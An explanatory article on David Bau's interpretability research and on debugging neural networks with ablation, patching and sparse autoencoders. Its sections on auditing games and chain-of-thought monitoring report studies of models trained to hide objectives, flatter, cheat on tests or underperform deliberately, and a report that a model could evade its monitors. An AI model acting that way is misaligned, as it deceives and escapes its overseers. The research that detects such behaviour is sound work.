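# Debugging and Editing the Internals of Machine-Learning Systems: The Aims of a Research Group

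## Machine-learned programs and the group that wants to open them

A neural network is a computer program that gets its detailed instructions from an automatic procedure called training, not from a programmer. Such programs now write text, draw pictures and classify images, but most people who use or build them know only what goes in and what comes out. Interpretability research studies what happens in between. Some researchers in this field want to use the results the way a software engineer uses source code, to find the cause of a fault and repair it there. The group led by David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, has worked towards this aim since 2017, when he was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

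### How training produces a program

A network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on one number. The weights (including the constants) stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers that the units compute are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights and activations together are the network's internals.

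A network small enough to check by hand can control a hallway lamp with two switches. The lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let x and y each be 1 if the corresponding switch is up and 0 if it is down. The middle layer has two units, A = max(0, x + y) and B = max(0, x + y − 1), and the output is A − 2B. The lamp is on if the output is above 0.5.

| x | y | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
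| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The expression max(0, …) replaces a negative result with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and no weighted sum gets all four cases right.

Suppose training starts with a weight of −1 where the finished network has −2. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. The standard procedure, gradient descent, measures the error (here the squared difference, which is 1), calculates how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. For this weight, the slope is twice the difference between output and target, times the activation of B, or 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. A step of one tenth of the slope takes the weight from −1 to −1.2 and the output from 1 to 0.8. If the other weights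 are held fixed, repeating this step brings the weight ever closer to −2. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, and a large language model has billions of them.

Nobody writes down the rule "exactly one switch". The engineer supplies examples, a measure of error and a layout of layers, and training encodes the rule in the weights. A network's learned program is the computation it performs after training. A person can understand the lamp network's program just by looking at the weights. A counts the switches that are up, and B cancels the count when there are two. Nobody can do this just by looking at a network with billions of weights.

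Image networks repeat the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), treats the whole grid of copies as one unit. It shows, for example, a unit in the image classifier VGG-16 that responds to the upper bodies of two players in a photograph of a baseball field. A representation is a pattern of activations, in one unit or across many, that carries a particular piece of information. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation, as A and B do for the lamp.

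### Three kinds of model

Most of the group's experiments concern three kinds of network. In a lecture on the first decade of interpretability, Fong (2022) dated these networks to 2014, 2017 and 2020.

The oldest is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the other network scores how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. After training, the generator alone makes the pictures.

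Transformer language models date from 2017 and underlie today's chatbots. Such a model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately.

A diffusion model, the newest of the three, also makes pictures. During training, it receives images with added noise and is adjusted until it estimates the noise well. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, usually guided by a written description.

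### Four techniques

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. In the lamp network, setting B to zero changes only one of the four cases. When both switches are up, the output becomes 2 and the lamp lights when it should be off.

The same operation can repair a network of realistic size. In an appendix to his thesis, Bau describes an image generator in which some units were associated with visible blemishes in the pictures. He measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The untouched generator scored 43.16. Switching off 20 units that people had picked out by eye lowered the score to 27.14. An automatic method did almost as well. For each unit, it compared the 10,000 images that activated the unit most, out of 200,000, with real photographs. Switching off the 20 units with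 the worst results gave a score of 27.6, though only half of them were on the human list. Switching off 20 random units as a control left the score almost unchanged at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to find which of them cause a difference in output. In the lamp network, having one switch up gives A = 1, B = 0 and an output of 1, while having both up gives A = 2, B = 1 and an output of 0. Copying A from the two-switch run into the one-switch run gives 2 − 0 = 2, and the lamp stays on. Copying B instead gives 1 − 2 = −1, and the lamp goes off. The information that distinguishes the two cases therefore affects the output through B. Unlike ablation, which shows that a component is needed for something, patching can show which piece of information the component carries.

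Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller set of examples. Engineers ordinarily use it to change a model's behaviour, and they need not know what happens to the weights. On his present home page, *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, Bau summarises a study in which he and his colleagues compared a language model before and after fine-tuning on a task that requires keeping track of several entities in a text. The circuit that performed the task after fine-tuning already existed beforehand, and its parts had the same roles. The researchers could also improve performance by copying activations between the two versions of the model. The study covers one task, and other kinds of fine-tuning may well build new circuits, but it illustrates how inspecting a model's internals can show whether fine-tuning has built a new circuit or improved an existing one, which a rise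 in test scores cannot show.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to handle this. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If **a** is the list of activations, the autoencoder finds dictionary entries **d**₁, **d**₂, … and amounts f₁, f₂, … such that **a** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the amounts, which drives most of them to zero. If two units always rise and fall together, the autoencoder can describe them with one entry for the pair, at a smaller penalty than with two separate entries. Because the dictionary is learned, a person still has to work out what each entry stands for.

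### The argument from algorithms to ignorance

Someone who worked out the lamp network's weights by hand would know why the lamp goes off when both switches are up, but someone who got the same weights from a training run might not. Bau bases the epilogue of his thesis on this difference.

In Bau's account, computer science has centred on the study of algorithms since the 1930s, and writing an algorithm has shown that its author understands the problem, because a person has to understand a problem to turn every detail of its solution into code. He calls this a constructive proof of understanding and links it to the physicist Richard Feynman's saying that he did not understand what he could not create. A learned program may solve a problem without anyone understanding the solution, in which case its existence proves only that a training procedure found it.

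Bau credits Alan Turing with foreseeing this. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered how to program a machine to pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that about sixty workers could write the program by hand in fifty years, but suggested a quicker method, which was to write a simple program for a child's mind and then educate it. He remarked that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

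Bau stops quoting there, but Turing went on to say in the same sentence that the teacher might still, to some extent, predict the pupil's behaviour. The omission matters because an engineer can know a good deal about what a system will do while knowing very little about how it does it. Turing also observed that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will improve it. Bau's group took up a similar programme almost seventy years later.

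Bau acknowledges ignorance about learned programs but argues that "not knowing does not mean there is nothing to know". He concludes that computer scientists will have to study these programs by observation, hypothesis and experiment, much as biologists study what evolution has produced. They will also be unable to assume, as they usually do, that a program reflects the purposes of a reasonable author.

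The premise somewhat overstates how well people understand hand-written software. Programmers copy code they do not understand, and no single person understands the whole of a large operating system. A hand-written program can also be opaque to outsiders. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. But Turing knew how it worked and could have shown the instructions to a colleague. With a learned program, there is nobody to ask how it works, and although its weights can be inspected, nobody wrote them to be read.

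The conclusion is harder to fault, partly because it is more limited than it may seem. It is that a network nobody understands may still contain something to understand. Only experiments can settle whether the structure inside a large network is simple enough for people to grasp, and the experiments in the thesis all concern image networks.

### The group and its stated aims

Bau came to research after more than twenty years in the software industry, according to his curriculum vitae, including work on the Internet Explorer browser at Microsoft and on Google Talk and Google Image Search at Google. He began his doctorate at MIT in 2015 under Antonio Torralba, a computer-vision researcher, spent a year at Harvard in Martin Wattenberg's laboratory, and joined Northeastern University's Khoury College of Computer Sciences in 2022. Northeastern's *David Bau* page lists him as an assistant professor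 working on machine learning and human–computer interaction. He has advised eleven doctoral students. Among his former postdoctoral fellows, Aaron Mueller is now a professor at Boston University and Sam Marks is a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic. Since 2024 Bau has also directed the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models. The US National Science Foundation funds the $9 million project.

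The industrial background may explain why the group takes so much of its vocabulary from software engineering, but the earliest statement of its aims is broader. In *Network Dissection*, a blog post about his first paper at MIT, Bau (2017) named transparency as one of the principal challenges facing humanity, by which he meant how people can keep comprehension and control as they build ever more complex systems. His part of the problem was "cracking open the black box" of deep networks, which he called "self-programming systems" that engineers were already building into everyday life.

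In the paper, Bau and his co-authors took a modest first step, on the principle that anyone who wants to improve something should first measure it. They measured how well the activity of single units in image networks matched visual concepts that people had labelled. Single units matched much better than random mixtures of the same units. The mixtures carry the same information, so a network's usefulness alone does not explain why its individual units line up with human concepts. Bau took the result only as a hint that networks may break problems down in ways people understand, and he announced a longer research programme.

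By the time of Bau's thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, the aim had moved from measuring networks' internals to changing them. On the thesis website, Bau wrote that understanding internals "will allow us to debug, manipulate, and reprogram them". His reason was that networks learn concepts and rules that nobody labelled in the training data. His example was a GAN with a set of units for doors. A painting program built on it lets the user switch these units on at a chosen place in a picture. The generator then draws a door there, in a size and shape that suit the surroundings, but in some places, such as the sky, it draws none. Bau hoped that "machine teaching" would one day replace mere machine learning, with models and human experts teaching each other as members of an engineering team.

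In August 2021, Bau announced his move to Northeastern. In *Assistant Professor at NEU Khoury*, Bau (2021) called the internal structure of deep networks "a grand and fundamental research question" with many practical implications. The research has since shifted from GANs to language and diffusion models. In *Interpretable Neural Networks*, a page about the laboratory, Bau writes that "understanding, anticipating, and controlling" these models becomes more urgent as they grow more powerful.

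The current home page keeps the sentence about a grand research question and adds a goal. Bau writes there that the group aims to lay the groundwork for "human-AI collaborative software engineering", in which people and models both teach and learn from each other. A working partnership of this kind is still a goal, and the thesis website described the same hope in almost the same words. The emphasis has changed more than the aim, moving from comprehension and control in 2017 to debugging and reprogramming around 2021 and collaboration now. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) sorts the laboratory's purposes into adversarial, empowering and scientific ones.

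Other laboratories share much of the aim, often under the name of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks. The CRISP Group at Harvard pursues it for both biological and artificial neural systems. A 2025 survey of the field's open problems had 29 authors, including Bau, from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. His own group is a convenient main example because it has stated its aims publicly since 2017 and its published work ranges from measuring single units to rewriting the weights of a finished model.

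## Why testing from outside may not be enough

Most people who check a model run it on many inputs and look at the outputs. This is enough for the hallway lamp, because four tests cover every case. In his thesis and a talk, *Resilience and Interpretability* (Bau, 2024), David Bau argues that larger networks need more, because tests cover only a sample of what a model does. Training also gives a model concepts and rules that nobody asked for, so the people who write the tests do not know everything they should test for. In his view, some failures will therefore come as a surprise, and to respond to them, people need to understand what the system was doing, be able to control it, and have permission to step in.

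### What a sample of outputs can miss

Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 random tests all pass is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If the public then sends the model a million requests a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors because a sample of outputs gives no direct sign of what a model cannot produce. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for omissions in image generators. Researchers already knew that GANs tend to omit some of the variety in their training data, but scores such as the Fréchet Inception Distance could not show what was missing.

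One of the study's two methods, segmentation statistics, needs only the pictures. A separate network labels every pixel of 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs with one of 336 classes, such as bed, curtain or person. The researchers then compare the average area that each class covers. They also condensed the comparison into a single number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

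‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

Here μ is the list of average areas and Σ is the covariance table, which records how the areas of different classes vary together. The letters g and t stand for generated pictures and training photographs. The distance was 428.4 for a bedroom generator called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, which roughly indicates the measurement noise. Even StyleGAN's pictures contained too few doors, wardrobes and people, and those from a Progressive GAN trained on churches contained too few people, cars and fences.

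The other method, layer inversion, uses the generator's internals. It starts from a real photograph that contains a missing class and looks for the closest picture the generator can make. Searching over the generator's random input numbers works for small GANs but failed for one with 15 layers. The researchers therefore split the generator in two and searched for activations at the split that would make the later layers reproduce the photograph. The later layers can draw anything the whole generator can, so if they cannot draw an object, the whole generator cannot either. To find a starting point for the search, the researchers trained another network, layer by layer, to run the generator backwards. A penalty kept the search close to activations the early layers would normally produce.

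The reconstructions were nearly perfect for pictures that the generator itself had made. When it reconstructed photographs of churches, it left out large human figures and drew the scene as if they had never been there, rather than drawing them badly. A bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

This is good evidence that the generator does not draw large figures from anything close to its normal activations. It is not quite proof that the generator cannot draw them, because the researchers could measure the search's accuracy only on the generator's own pictures, and the penalty discouraged the search from trying unusual activations.

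The study gives the first premise less support than its title suggests. The researchers found the missing classes from output statistics alone, so testing from outside can reveal what a model leaves out. The method worked because they had the training photographs for comparison and a list of things to count. It would have missed the omission of anything not on the list, such as an architectural style. The study is still consistent with a weaker premise, that a test finds only what its designers thought to measure. Layer inversion did not explain the omissions, and Bau and colleagues left open why a GAN omits people but draws rarer things, such as fountains.

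The second premise concerns things that test designers are likely to overlook. In Bau's thesis, a generator trained on photographs of churches also learned to draw watermarks. In his talk, Bau showed a diffusion model's pictures of doctors, all men, and said that such models often amplify the biases in their training data. A tester can see both faults without looking inside the network, though the second shows up only in a batch of pictures. Rules that take effect only in unusual circumstances are harder to detect.

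### Reliability, robustness and resilience

In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. Bau was on his way to give the talk and got stuck in Zurich, where the update had also brought down his hotel's management system. The staff could not look up reservations, the electronic keys did not work, and guests filled the lobby.

Bau used the episode to separate three properties that engineers may want from a system. Reliability is good performance on average, which AI developers pursue with evaluations and benchmarks. Robustness is good performance in rare situations that someone has anticipated, especially attacks. Developers pursue it by red teaming, or attacking their own system to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Resilience is the ability of a system, and of the people and institutions around it, to cope with something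 nobody anticipated. A hotel system that has run for twenty years and has had all its known security holes patched can be reliable and robust, but the hotel can still come to a halt.

By the afternoon, the hotel had partly recovered. One employee took guests up in the lift and opened their rooms with a master key. The front desk allocated rooms on paper spreadsheets, with each clerk responsible for certain floors. A separate card machine still took payments, and the clerks decided for themselves whether to believe guests who said they had already paid. Bau's explanation for the recovery was that the staff understood what the software had been doing, could do it another way, and were allowed to use their judgement. None of this was true of the lights and heating. Every hour the lights came on and the heating went off, and the front desk could not help. The staff did not understand what the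 system was doing and could not control it, and safety rules forbade them to cut the power.

The story is a good argument for resilience but a weaker one for opening up networks. The staff got people into their rooms without looking at the software's code, because they knew from the outside what the software was for. With a manual switch, they wouldn't have needed to understand the heating program either. Similarly, a company whose model misbehaves can often go back to an older version or turn the model off without knowing the cause. Knowledge of the internals becomes valuable when the company has no acceptable substitute for the model, or when the older version may have the same fault.

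The claim that permission is needed is easier to defend. Bau pointed out that the companies that train the largest models also control their later adjustment, even though he estimated that the electricity costs about $100 million for training and only about $1,000 for fine-tuning. Even when the weights are published, running a model like Llama 3 405B takes about $2 million of hardware, a barrier that the National Deep Inference Fabric is meant to lower. People who depend on a model but have no access to its internals cannot fix it themselves, however good the science of interpretability becomes.

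### Auditing games

To test whether examining a model's internals helps people find a hidden fault, researchers can plant one and see who finds it. They call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. Sam Marks, Bau's former postdoctoral fellow, and his colleagues used such a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave it the objective of getting high scores from a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective.

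Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the success to inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, but this was one of several techniques in the game. Another technique, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user. One game with four teams cannot show how much each technique contributed, and people who know the answer cannot play again. Taylor and colleagues ran a different game in 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

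In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided the shortage of players by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, varying how they taught the behaviour and how they trained the model not to reveal it. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

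With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all behavioural, and each used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Having the target continue plain text outside its chat format raised the success rate to 58.0%. Having it write the user's messages raised the rate to 53.2%, and choosing the first words of its answer raised it to 51.6%. Internal tools helped much less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points.

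Individual cases varied more than the averages suggest. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 run of 16 by chatting, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. The agent found it in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but in two versions of the model it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs of 16 by having the model write user messages, because the invented users kept claiming to work for Anthropic.

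Part of the problem was that the auditing agent made poor use of the evidence. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use such evidence better.

Results like these can also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find the quirks with four internal tools. The tools' success varied greatly with the training method. Blending the quirk into a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, often made it harder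 to find. Training a second model on the outputs of the first usually made it even harder. Internal tools may therefore do worse on natural faults than on planted ones.

Bau's group has reached a mixed result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to answer medical questions with a planted bias about the patient's sex, age or race, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but one made the age bias harder to find. Internal tools therefore help with some faults, though nobody can yet say reliably which ones, and the 2026 benchmarks do not show that looking inside generally beats testing.

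### The case for working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that the search for circuits is a mistake in principle. They treat a large network as a complex system, in which many weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Such a short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

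Some attempts to study models' internals have had disappointing results. One popular method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but the highlighting barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the classifier's layers with random numbers. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task and got only a partial explanation. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

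Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. This still means studying the network's internals rather than going back to testing from outside, so they disagree with Bau about the level at which to study the network. They disagree less than the essay's title implies, because one of the three puzzles Bau set for the field in 2024 was what information such a pattern encodes. The other two were how weights turn one pattern into another and how patterns travel through the network to produce reasoning.

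The argument about size counts against trying to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but a repair rarely needs such an explanation. Bau removed blemishes from generated pictures by switching off 20 units, without having to explain the rest of the network. The worry about unusual cases applies to coarse descriptions at least as much as to detailed ones. Weather forecasters ignore molecules, but they still work at an intermediate level of detail, using physical laws to calculate how small blocks of air behave. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose 2025 essay in favour of interpretability prompted the objection, also wants interpretability for a purpose that steering cannot serve. Models now predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people do not understand, and interpretability may help scientists learn what those patterns are.

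*AuditBench* included a top-down tool, honesty steering, which changes the model's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. It cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. However, a similar tool based on confessions was among the best internal tools, while sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. The benchmark therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about autoencoders more than their confidence in top-down methods.

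### Reading what the model writes

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Reading it is much easier than interpreting activations, and if it is accurate, internal tools may reveal little more.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on up to four of ten listed attributes. Some models learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false rule confidently, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one further kind of evidence, and had to predict the others. The table gives the agent's accuracy in per cent.

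| Evidence for the agent | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching, the best internal tool, estimates how much each attribute contributed to a decision. It helped about equally whatever the model wrote. Most of the other internal tools detected which attributes were in the input but gave little indication of which ones affected the decision.

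Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any such tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. W can raise the best possible accuracy in predicting Y by at most √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)), where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If a true explanation already determines Y, I is zero and the tool cannot improve accuracy.

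Some tools may have done poorly partly because the models were damaged. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, which restored some of their general ability. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models that recovered most, though this is only a correlation. For their medical models, they also measured how often the written reasoning openly used the planted bias. This rate correlated strongly (0.79) with the auditor's success when the auditor had no internal tools, so reading what the model wrote worked well when the model put its bias into words.

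Models may not continue to reveal their misbehaviour in their chains of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring these chains of thought valuable but "fragile". In a document released with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, The Stack reported. Monitorability is how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour appears in its chain of thought. According to the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI measured it both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the model had an incentive to evade the monitor.

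OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though it said this finding came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade them. It had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Less readable reasoning is therefore not evidence of worse behaviour, but it makes bad behaviour harder to catch by reading.

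Future designs may leave auditors less reasoning to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until the reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. An auditor without readable reasoning could still examine the activations, but in *Pando*'s models without trained explanations, the best internal tool raised accuracy by less than five percentage points.

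## What debuggability means for a trained network

Debugging starts once someone has noticed a fault, whereas an auditor looks for faults that nobody has noticed. Suppose a payroll program pays one worker twice. The programmer states what is wrong, finds an input that makes it happen again, and runs the program in a debugger, a tool that stops it at a chosen line and shows the value of each variable. The programmer steps from line to line to find the cause, then corrects the code and reruns the program's tests to check that nothing else broke.

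Debuggability is how far a system lets people observe a fault, find its cause, repair it and check the repair. It depends on the fault and the people as well as the system. For example, an engineer who has a model's weights can do more of this than a customer who has only a chat window.

### The steps of debugging, applied to a network

*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) defines model debugging, by analogy with software, as the search for whatever in the architecture, data processing or training causes errors. This definition suits engineers who are still training a network, but even they can't easily identify the cause from the symptom. According to *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), badly chosen training steps, a layer that has stopped passing on a signal, wrongly scaled data, and an error measure unsuited to the task can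 all produce the same disappointing results.

People who receive a finished network may have neither its training data nor the money to train it again. They have its weights and whatever they can observe while it runs. The table shows how much they can do with these at each step.

| Step | What a network offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| State what is wrong | Outputs that people can score | A specification of correct behaviour |
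| Reproduce the fault | Exact replay from the same weights, input and random numbers | Very little, for anyone who has all three |
| Observe the state | Every weight and every activation | Named variables |
| Find the cause | Freedom to change any activation and run the network again | Separable modules |
| Repair it | Freedom to change any weight or switch off any unit | A faulty line that does only one job |
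| Check that nothing else broke | Automatic tests on thousands of inputs | Boundaries that limit how far a change can spread |

Networks are easier to replay and observe than much ordinary software. A fault in a web service may depend on the order in which two users clicked, and may never recur. In a network, the same input and random numbers give the same activations, apart from rounding differences between machines.

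The difficulty is making sense of what the engineer sees. A debugger might show that a variable called "balance" is −40, but in a network the engineer finds thousands of numbers without names. A network also isn't divided into functions, each with its own job and a known list of inputs. Some researchers try to get cleaner divisions by training models with few connections, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

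The lack of a specification is a different problem, because no amount of observation can make up for it. Training measures error against a set of examples, but the examples may contain the fault. Many hand-written programs also lack a written specification, but their programmers can usually say what they meant the programs to do.

### Switching off the units behind blemishes

The blemished image generator in Bau's thesis illustrates these steps. It was a GAN that generated pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers worked on a layer with 512 units. The fault was visible in the pictures, and anyone with the weights and the random numbers used to generate a picture could reproduce that picture.

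Bau and his colleagues looked for the cause by hand. For each unit, they looked at the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated it most, and marked the unit if those pictures had obvious blemishes. Finding 20 such units typically took ten minutes. A marked unit might merely be active whenever something else causes a blemish, so the researchers tested the marked units by switching them off. This cut the Fréchet distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off random units made no difference.

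The automatic method, which scored each unit by Fréchet distance, agreed with the human choice on only half the units. One unit that a person had marked scored just 13.35, while an unmarked one scored 30.80. The measure compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss a small blemish that a person would notice. It can also give a unit a high score simply because the pictures that activate it are all of one kind. Switching off all 30 units on either list gave a distance of 26.1, only slightly better than switching off the 20 chosen by hand.

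The researchers also collected 20,000 judgements from online workers, who found the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time. When the researchers switched off random units instead, the figure was 49.9%, which is about chance.

The check for side effects was less thorough. The researchers calculated the distances from 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the marked units, so 43.16 describes pictures likely to have blemishes, not the generator's usual output. Bau reports that the unblemished parts of the repaired pictures stayed the same, but the scores do not cover the rest of the generator's pictures. The researchers showed which units produced the blemishes but not why training had created those units, and another generator trained in the same way might well have them too.

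Switching off 20 units does not always remove what people want removed. For objects such as chairs, Bau and his colleagues looked for the set of units with the largest average causal effect, which is the average area the object covers with the units forced on minus the average area with them forced off. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try, so the researchers gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly they intervened on it. They used gradient descent to adjust these numbers to maximize the effect, with a penalty that kept them low for units that contributed little.

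In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off the 20 units most closely tied to people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects. Doing the same for tables and chairs only made them smaller or fewer. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, as hard as tables and chairs were to remove from conference rooms. Bau hypothesizes that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned it as an essential part of the scene. If so, an engineer can easily remove an occasional blemish by switching off units, but may need a different kind of repair for a fault that the rest of the picture depends on.

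### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

A classifier that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is harder to debug than a network whose output has visible blemishes, because it can pass every available test. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Bau co-wrote, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created such a fault on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier that had learned only to recognise gender would have made no mistakes on this data.

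The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To repair it, Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They began by rewriting the model's activations as sparse-autoencoder features and looking for the features that most affected the classifier's accuracy on the training data.

Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from slopes. They multiplied the slope of the output with respect to each feature by the change in that feature. In the lamp network with both switches up, the slope with respect to B is −2, and switching B off changes B from 1 to 0. The estimated change in the output is −2 × (0 − 1) = 2, which is exact because the output is a weighted sum of A and B. In a larger network, the slope can change between the feature's actual value and zero, so they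 measured it at ten points in that range.

This gave a circuit of 67 features. For each feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most without it. They switched off the 55 features they judged irrelevant to a person's profession, such as one that promoted language associated with women. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same one-sided data.

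The table gives the results, in per cent, on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50 is chance. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
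| SHIFT and further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with the balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Switching off most of the circuit made the classifier much better at its intended task. When the researchers used their own judgement to choose which features to switch off, the classifier did as well overall as when the choice was made using the correct labels, and better for the worst-off group. Further training on the same data that had caused the fault then helped, presumably because the classifier could no longer rely on most of the gender features and had to use the features that remained. The researchers gave up on applying SHIFT to single neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

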